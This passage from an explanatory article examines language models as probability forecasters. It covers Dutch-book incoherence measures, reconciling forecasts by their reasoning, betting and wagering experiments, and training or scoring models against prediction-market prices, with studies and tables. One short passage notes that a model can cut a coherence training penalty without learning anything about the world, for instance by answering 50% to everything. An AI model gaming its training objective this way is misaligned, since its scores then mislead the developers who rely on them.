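On an exchange, profits like this attract traders, whose orders correct the prices. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and buyers are offering 53, 33 and 18 cents for their Yes contracts, or $1.04 in total. The matching No contracts cost 47, 67 and 82 cents, or $1.96. Polymarket lets a trader convert the three No contracts into $2 immediately, for a profit of 4 cents.

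If the three Yes contracts cost only 96 cents together, buying them all also guarantees 4 cents. But Polymarket offers no conversion in that direction, so the trader has to wait for settlement. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) examined order books from April and May 2026 and found that gaps traders could close by conversion were much rarer than gaps that required waiting, and seemed to close faster.

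By one estimate, traders made $1.086 million by converting contracts in markets listed up to the end of 2025, and only $32,000 by holding complete sets until settlement. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) put arbitrage profits on Polymarket at about $40 million, but it also included profits from price gaps between related markets.

### A model asked one question at a time

Nobody trades against a language model's forecasts, and a model that answers each question in a separate session can't see its other answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the resulting incoherence in 15 models. Each model received a stock's last 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. It answered 14 such questions per stock, each in a new session.

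A model's incoherence can be measured by the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts with contracts whose payouts total $1. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its complement 0.55, the trader sells half a contract on each and makes 7.5 cents. This profit matches the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, which is to lower each by 7.5 points, to 0.525 and 0.475.

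In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. Trading a third of a contract on each event guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but there was little accuracy to gain, because next-day returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who quoted the same long-run frequencies every day would score about 0.205.

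Coherence also depended on the prompt. Naming the company or adding a news headline made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and details irrelevant to returns could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

### Scoring forecasters by arbitrage

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, proposed using arbitrage to evaluate forecasts about events years away. Their measure assumes that the forecaster adjusts its price as the trader buys, which keeps the profit finite. If the forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

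−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The arbitrage profit is zero when p and q, the forecasts for an event and its negation, add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55 give a profit of 0.023, while 0.99 and 0.16, which also add up to 1.15, give 0.099 because an error of a few points matters more near certainty. A pair fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60.

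Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions based on news articles. It did better on the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either alone, failing 24% and 23% of the time, respectively.

Some checks predicted accuracy well. One tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. Across forecasters, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check that the chances of A and not-A add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate. These figures come from at most 15 forecasters,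 several of which were the same model with a different prompt, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

A more direct test is to make a forecaster consistent and see whether it becomes more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and replaces its answers with the probabilities an arbitrageur would move them to. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.55, the system changes these to 0.526 and 0.474. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks, and their accuracy did not reliably improve.

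*Revealed Rationality* (2026) and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) propose using Dutch-book profits as a penalty when training models. This training needs no outcomes, so it can use questions about the distant future. But a model can reduce the penalty without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks, including the one on opposites.

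### Reconciling forecasts by their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy by training a second model to read the reasoning behind inconsistent forecasts. Their method has three steps:

1. **Related questions:** Claude Opus 4.7 writes a cluster of questions around each original one. The cluster can include the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen (a partition), and a chain of nested events, such as winning by at least 5 points and winning by at least 1 point. Clusters average about seven questions.
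2. **Separate forecasts:** GPT-5.1 searches the news and answers every question independently, giving a probability and its reasoning.
3. **Reconciliation:** Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, reads the whole cluster and answers yes or no to each question. The new forecast comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", by the same division that defined a model's credence earlier.

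Qwen3.6 is trained to minimize the sum of three penalties with nearly equal weights: the Brier score on original questions with known outcomes, the inconsistency within each cluster, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The test questions all came out after Qwen3.6's release, so the model could not have seen their outcomes in training.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After reconciliation | Change |
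|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Squared gap, opposites | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −89% |
| Squared gap, partitions | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90% |
| Nested events in the wrong order | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −83% |

The original gaps were large. The square root of 0.0468 is 0.22, so the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically summed to about 22 percentage points above or below 100%. For partitions, the gap was 47 points.

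Most of the gap for opposites was random variation between runs. If a gap were pure noise, averaging ten runs would cut its square by 90%. Averaging cut the squared gap by 76% for opposites but only 21% for partitions, which implies that noise made up about 85% of the squared gap for opposites and 24% for partitions. People show a similar contrast. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), their probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more alternatives add up to more than 1.

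Yuan and colleagues also tested simpler methods and versions of their own method with one part changed:

| Method | Brier score | Gaps in opposites and partitions | Nested events in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| No reasoning shown | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
| No inconsistency penalty | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of a cluster | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
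| Average of ten runs | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the reasoning. The inconsistency penalty had no measurable effect on accuracy, since the Brier score was slightly better without it but well within chance (p = 0.70). The clusters of related questions weren't needed for accuracy either, because reading ten runs of the same question worked about as well. Even the plain average of ten runs was not significantly worse than the full method (p = 0.21). The penalty and the clusters did make the forecasts much more consistent.

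### Why projection gains so little

Projection replaces the forecasts with the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance. It turns 0.60 and 0.55 into 0.525 and 0.475. If the event happens, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.4625 to 0.4513. If it doesn't, the sum falls from 0.5625 to 0.5513. Like the trader's profit, the improvement of 0.011 is the same whether or not the event happens.

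Projection always lowers the total squared error of an incoherent set of forecasts, because the outcomes obey the coherence rules, but it can make individual forecasts worse. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 point and a 50% chance that the same candidate wins by at least 5. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct until projection changed it.

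The Brier scores in the tables cover only the original questions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.1517 on those and a worse 0.1765 on the opposite events. Splitting each gap evenly between an event and its opposite would give both a score of 0.1524, which is the average of the two scores (0.1641) minus a quarter of the squared gap (0.0468). That is much better for the opposites but no better for the originals. Projection over whole clusters did somewhat better, at 0.1474. The reasoning, unlike the numbers alone, sometimes shows which forecast in a cluster has the best evidence behind it.

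### Coherent and miscalibrated

When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent, its forecasts satisfied every constraint, but its Brier score got worse. The rules of probability only require forecasts to be consistent with each other, so coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate.

Changing a model's temperature can make its forecasts miscalibrated even though they still add up to 100%. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model's forecasts for three candidates are 50%, 30% and 20%, and that these are calibrated. At a temperature of 0.5, the forecasts become overconfident, at 66%, 24% and 11% (the total is 101% because of rounding). At a temperature of 2, they become underconfident, at 42%, 32% and 26%.

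### Asking models to bet

Traders risk their own money, which gives them a reason to bet more when they are more confident. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested whether pretend money has a similar effect on models. Three models predicted whether six other models had answered each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, they also started with 1 million units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on every prediction, with instructions to maximize their final balance.

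Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Larger bets were right more often:

| Coins bet | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Todasco concludes that bets show confidence that a yes-or-no answer does not. The table probably overstates how much they show, because large bets were easier to make in the rounds where the models were more accurate anyway. The models received the results after each round of 25 questions, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Over the same period, the average balance available for betting grew from 1 million to 4.3 million coins.

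Much of the learning may also have been about which models were weak. Four of the six answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86% of the time.

Even a perfectly rational bet in this game would not be a probability. Each correct prediction won the amount bet, each wrong one lost it, and the total bet in a round could not exceed the balance. A model maximizing its expected balance should bet 100,000 coins on each of its surest predictions, as far as its balance allows, and one coin on each of the others. Its bets would show which predictions it was surer of, but not whether it was 75% or 95% sure. Todasco also didn't ask the models to state their confidence, so the experiment can't show that betting works better than asking.

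A trader who loses $1,000 has less to spend and less influence on future prices. A model owns nothing, and its LLMCoin balance at the end of a session affects neither its parameters nor how much anyone relies on it later. The amount it bets is another number it writes, shaped by its training and by the prompt, including the prompt's talk of money. A bet has consequences only if somebody uses the result to train the model or to decide how much weight to give its next forecast. Training with a Brier penalty on stated confidence, described earlier, already uses forecast results to train the model, without any mention of money.

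### Bets that determine weight

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, gave bets both kinds of consequence. Each model submits a forecast and a wager w, and the combined forecast is the average weighted by wagers. If one model says 80% and wagers 0.3, and another says 40% and wagers 0.1, the result is 70%. Once the outcome is known, each model receives:

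payout = w × (own score − others' score − c × w)

The scores come from a proper scoring rule, and c is a positive constant. The first part of the formula rewards a model for scoring better than the others, and the last part subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the wager w. If a model estimates that it will beat the others' score by A, its expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A / (2c). With c = 1 and an expected advantage of 0.2, the best wager is 0.1. If a model estimates that it will do worse than the others, its best wager is zero, which gives its forecast no weight.

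Each language model has a small additional network that takes the model's activations as input and outputs a wager. Training on the payouts adjusts only this network. The wager becomes an estimate of the model's advantage on each question, learned from earlier results.

In one experiment, four copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, but only one copy saw the relevant abstract. A copy was right 87.6% of the time with the abstract and 63.1% without it. Combining the four answers gave an accuracy of 71.7% with equal weights, 79.2% when weighted by confidence, and 87.0% when weighted by wagers. The network that set each copy's wager had learned to detect when that copy had useful information. But the wager-weighted forecasts were worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098 compared with 0.023.

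Confidence can be a particularly poor guide when new information makes a forecast less certain. On a set of artificial forecasting questions, the copy of the model that had the new evidence correctly moved toward 50%, while the other copies stayed confident and wrong. The combined forecast's KL divergence from the correct forecast was 0.61 with weights based on confidence, 0.26 with equal weights and 0.02 with wagers.

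The payout rule can itself create an arbitrage opportunity. Suppose two models with equal wagers forecast 20% and 80%. Their average Brier penalty is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34 whatever happens. A third model with no information about the event can forecast 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25 either way, and make a sure profit with a small wager. Luo and colleagues prevent this in a second version by comparing each model's score with the score of the other models' average forecast. Here that average is also 50%, so the third model gains nothing.

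### Market corrections that don't apply to models

Some market corrections remove the effects of money, but no money is staked on a model's forecast. A contract that pays a dollar may trade at 96 cents a year before settlement only because buyers' money is locked up until then. Multiplying a model's 96% forecast by 1.04 would remove doubt that may be justified, unless the model simply copied the market price. A model's forecasts may well be worse for distant events, but not because of interest, and the errors need not grow as a discount does.

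The no-trade band around a market price comes from trading costs, so it can't be used to estimate how large a model's errors are likely to be. Changing a model's forecast from 50% to 52% incurs no fee, and a model has no bid and ask. Repeated runs produce a range of forecasts, but the width of that range measures variation between runs rather than trading costs.

Corrections for bookmakers' margins are a less obvious case, because a model's forecasts for mutually exclusive outcomes can also add up to 107%, and the same formulas will bring the total down to 100%. However, Shin's method assumes that the numbers were set by a bookmaker guarding against insiders, which isn't true of a model's forecasts. A bookmaker's total is also normally above 100%, whereas a model's can just as well be 90%. Similarly, subtracting 0.405 from the log odds removed the risk premium from the recession contract's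 price, but a model's forecast has no such premium to remove because a model has no income to protect.

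## Models that are shown, trained on or graded against prices

A language model has no money at stake, but the errors in market prices can still get into its forecasts and scores. A developer might put the price in the prompt, train the model to match prices, or score its forecasts against prices before the events are settled. The table follows three distortions from earlier sections along each route:

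| Contract | True probability | Price | Forecast after seeing the price | Forecast after training on prices | Penalty for the true probability when scored against the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, with a risk premium | 20% | 27.3 cents | 23.6% | 27.3% | 0.0053 |
| Certain event, settling in a year | 100% | 96 cents | 98% | 96% | 0.0016 |
| Overpriced longshot | 1% | 4 cents | 2.5% | 4% | 0.0009 |

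The fourth column assumes that the model would have given the true probability on its own but moves halfway to the price when it sees it. Halfway is realistic, since Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found in *ForecastGym* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash kept about half of its disagreement with the market when it could see the quotes.

### A price in the prompt

Prices are imperfect, but they usually contain more information than a model can gather on its own, so showing them to a model tends to help. Alur and colleagues tested this with the AIA Forecaster on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets:

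| Information given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
| (The price by itself, without a model) | 0.096 |

Showing the model the market price improved its score by 11% without search and by 12% with search. Without search, the model still scored worse than it would have by copying the price. With search, it scored better than the price, although the test had only 76 questions.

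In other tests, models that saw the price moved toward it but didn't reliably beat it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same search tools and 265 Polymarket questions. The models scored between 0.186 and 0.215 when they could see the price, which itself scored 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training in the study. A ranking of models can therefore reverse if some of them see the price and others don't.

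The wording around the price matters too. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, used 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a certain word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts a week ahead, using news and the previous call's transcript:

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| Model with the price as one more fact | 0.167 | 0.071 |
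| Model told to start from the price and update it | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Price | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| 70% price, 30% updated forecast | 0.139 | 0.067 |

Telling the model to start from the price made its forecasts better calibrated than the price but still less accurate. The model and the price were on opposite sides of 50% for 70 contracts, and the price was closer to the outcome on 42 of them. The model did better when the price was between 50 and 70 cents, where it was closer in 22 of 38 cases.

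Prices can also get into a prompt by accident, because news articles quote them. Tao and colleagues removed search results that showed the question's market price, and Alur and colleagues blocked the main prediction-market sites.

### Blending the price with a forecast

An analyst can instead withhold the price from the model and average the model's forecast with the price afterwards. Alur and colleagues did this with 322 contracts from liquid markets, each forecast on five dates. The price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126, but a blend with about a third of the weight on the model scored 0.106.

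A blend can beat both of its ingredients because their errors partly cancel. If w is the weight on the model and D is the average squared gap between the model's forecast and the price, then:

blend's score = w × model's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w) × D

The three scores imply that D is about 0.045, so the forecasts were typically about 21 points from the price. The blend's score is lowest when w is ½ − (0.126 − 0.111) / (2 × 0.045) = 0.33, which matches the weight Alur and colleagues estimated (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47).

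The formula also shows that blending is useless when D is no larger than the gap between the two scores, because the best weight on the model is then zero. Tao and colleagues found that even a blend weighted toward the market did worse than the market alone.

Kim and colleagues conclude from their blend that models can add value to efficient markets. The evidence is weak, since the blend improved on the price by only 0.001 and the contracts came from 70 earnings calls. The blend also counts the price twice. If the model has moved halfway to the price, a blend of 70% price and 30% model gives the price 85% of the weight.

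Blending a market price with a model's estimate reduces a distortion in the price but doesn't remove it. If a longshot is priced at 4 cents and the model's estimate is 1%, a blend that gives the model a third of the weight still comes out at 3%. Correcting the price before it goes into a blend or a prompt avoids this.

### Prices as the training target

Developers who train a model to forecast usually reward it according to what happened, so a model that correctly gives an event a 20% chance gets a bad score whenever the event occurs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, proposes instead using the prices of busy markets as approximate true probabilities.

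Levy first tested how much random outcomes slow learning, using arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy trained one small model on the answers themselves and another on random results, so that an answer of 30, for example, became 100 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of the problems right and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers got about 67.5%, so the random results taught the second model nothing useful.

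Levy then trained models on the 512 busiest Polymarket contracts, with a short news summary for each. The penalty was:

−price × ln(forecast) − (1 − price) × ln(1 − forecast)

The expected logarithmic penalty, calculated as if the price were the true probability, fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

That result shows that the small model learned to predict prices, but not that it forecast events better than Claude, because the test also used prices. If a longshot is priced at 4 cents but its true probability is 1%, a forecast of 4% has a penalty of 0.168 and a forecast of 1% has a penalty of 0.194, so training pushes the model toward the market's error.

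Random errors in prices largely average out over many training examples, but systematic ones don't. A model that can recognize a recession contract, a distant settlement date or a longshot will learn the usual distortion that goes with it. Training on outcomes instead avoids this bias but adds noise. For events with a true probability of 20%, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and the average of n independent outcomes has one of 40/√n. With 30 such events, that is 7.3 points, the same as the risk premium in the recession example, so prices are the better target there only if there are fewer than 30 comparable events.

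In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the outcome-based experiments used a training step that later work found to harm calibration, which weakens the case against training on outcomes. Afifi and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 2,113 questions, with the price hidden, and its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but both were worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

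### Prices as the yardstick

Outcomes can take months to arrive, while a price is available at once. The drawback is that a forecaster can get a perfect score by copying it. For a longshot with a true probability of 1% and a price of 4 cents, squared errors give:

| Forecast | Score against the price | Expected Brier score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0009 | 0.0099 |
| 4% | 0 | 0.0108 |
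| 7% | 0.0009 | 0.0135 |

When forecasts are scored against the price, the correct forecast does worse than one that copies the price and no better than a forecast of 7%, which is six points too high. The correct forecast scores best against outcomes, but only on average. It beats the copy by 0.0015 each time the event doesn't happen and trails it by 0.0585 each time it does, so one occurrence cancels the gain from 39 non-occurrences. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 180 independent events.

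When models are graded against prices, price errors unrelated to the models' errors add the same average penalty to every model, so they don't change the ranking. Errors that a model shares with the market lower its penalty, which gives models trained on prices an unfair advantage.

Scoring against market prices can still show which forecasts are better when the difference is large. Alur and colleagues scored forecasts for 1,750 questions on open markets against the current price. Forecasts made with search scored 0.052, and those made without it scored 0.091. A 4-cent pricing error adds only about 0.0016 to such a score, far too little to explain the gap. Scoring against outcomes on the 64 markets that had settled gave the same ranking, with 0.100 for forecasts made with search and 0.361 for those made without it. But if two models' scores differ by only 0.002, scoring against prices can't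 show which model is better.

### Frontier models against the market in 2026

The latest comparisons give conflicting results on whether models now forecast as well as markets. Tao and colleagues used 144 questions from markets that were open in September 2026, with prices between 10 and 90 cents at the start. Every model read the same stored search results and could not see the price. On the last forecast before each event, the market scored 0.176, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.208, three other models scored 0.217 to 0.220, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.244.

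On average, the models' forecasts were as well calibrated as the prices but had about half the resolution. The models lacked information that traders had. For one music album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. On standard sports bets, the models were within 0.004 of the market.

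Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report a better result for the models in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 54 questions that matched Polymarket contracts, as of July 1, 2026. When the models could choose their own searches, six scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index. Without search, all eight scored below the market.

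Free choice of searches may explain part of the difference, but searching after the event can also leak the outcome. Tao and colleagues found that, even with date filters, such searches all but gave away the outcome on 43% to 92% of questions, depending on the search service. Wang and colleagues screened every web page more strictly. Across all 287 of their questions, an archive of pages saved before the forecast date produced about four-fifths of the gain from search, so leaks probably aren't the main reason.

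The small sample is a bigger problem. If forecasts are typically 20 points from the price and the questions are close to even, the difference between the model's and the market's Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2 per question. Over 54 questions, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.027. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a model's possible advantage over a busy market is about 0.01 to 0.03. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 would take around 400 questions.

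### Accurate forecasts that lose money

A forecast can be better than the price and still not be worth trading on, because fees or lost interest can exceed the gap between the two. On Kalshi, buying No on the 4-cent longshot costs 96.27 cents with the taker fee. The contract is worth 99 cents, so the average gain is 2.73 cents. If it takes a year to settle, the same money would earn 3.85 cents in a savings account at 4%. The trade therefore earns less than the account unless the exchange pays interest on the position.

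Profit also depends on how much the trader bets on each contract. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, derive a rule for converting forecasts into bets. For the Brier score and a Yes/No contract, the rule is to buy 2 × (forecast − price) Yes contracts, or No contracts if the number is negative. The profit is then:

profit = improvement in Brier score over the price + (forecast − price)² − trading costs

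Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to one Yes contract priced at 50 cents, which is correct. It gives 52% to each of 50 other Yes contracts at the same price, but their true probability is 49%. The model's expected total squared error is 0.12 lower than the market's. Yet buying one of each contract has an expected loss of 10 cents, because the first gains 40 cents and the others lose 50 cents in total. The rule instead buys 0.8 of the first contract and 0.04 of each of the others, for an expected profit of 30 cents before costs.

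The middle term of the formula explains how a poor forecast can make money. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the price is 50 cents, the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%. The forecast is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, but the forecaster buys Yes and gains an average of 10 cents per contract before trading costs. To expect a profit on a single contract, a trader only needs the true probability to be above the price when buying Yes, or below it when buying No, by more than the trading costs.

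Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, therefore report forecast scores and betting returns separately. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 Kalshi events. The betting rule put $1 on every contract, on whichever side the model's forecast favored:

| Model | Brier score | ECE | Returned per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
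| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |

The market's Brier score was 0.187 and its ECE was 0.069. All three models were better calibrated than the prices but lost money. Grok-4 had a better Brier score than Claude but a lower return, although the margins of error on their returns overlap. GPT-5's Brier score is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because the prompts included the current prices. The betting rule made losses likely because it bet $1 whether a model disagreed with the price by 1 point or by 40.

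Tao and colleagues simulated $1 bets, including spreads and fees, only when a model's forecast differed from the market price by more than 5 points. All four models' bets lost money if sold at the next forecast date, two days later, because prices tended to move away from the forecasts. Gemini made no significant profit when it could see the quotes and choose its own trades.

Better betting rules may improve trading results. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and found gains from rules for choosing trades, sizing them and limiting risk, though the sample was modest. Gu and colleagues' rule made money in a live trial on Kalshi, but the trial lasted only a month.

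Someone who sells the recession contract at 27.3 cents when the true probability is 20% gains 7.3 cents on average. A forecaster who says 5% would sell too and gain the same average amount per contract, even though 5% is further from the true probability than the price is. A steady profit can also be payment for taking on risk.
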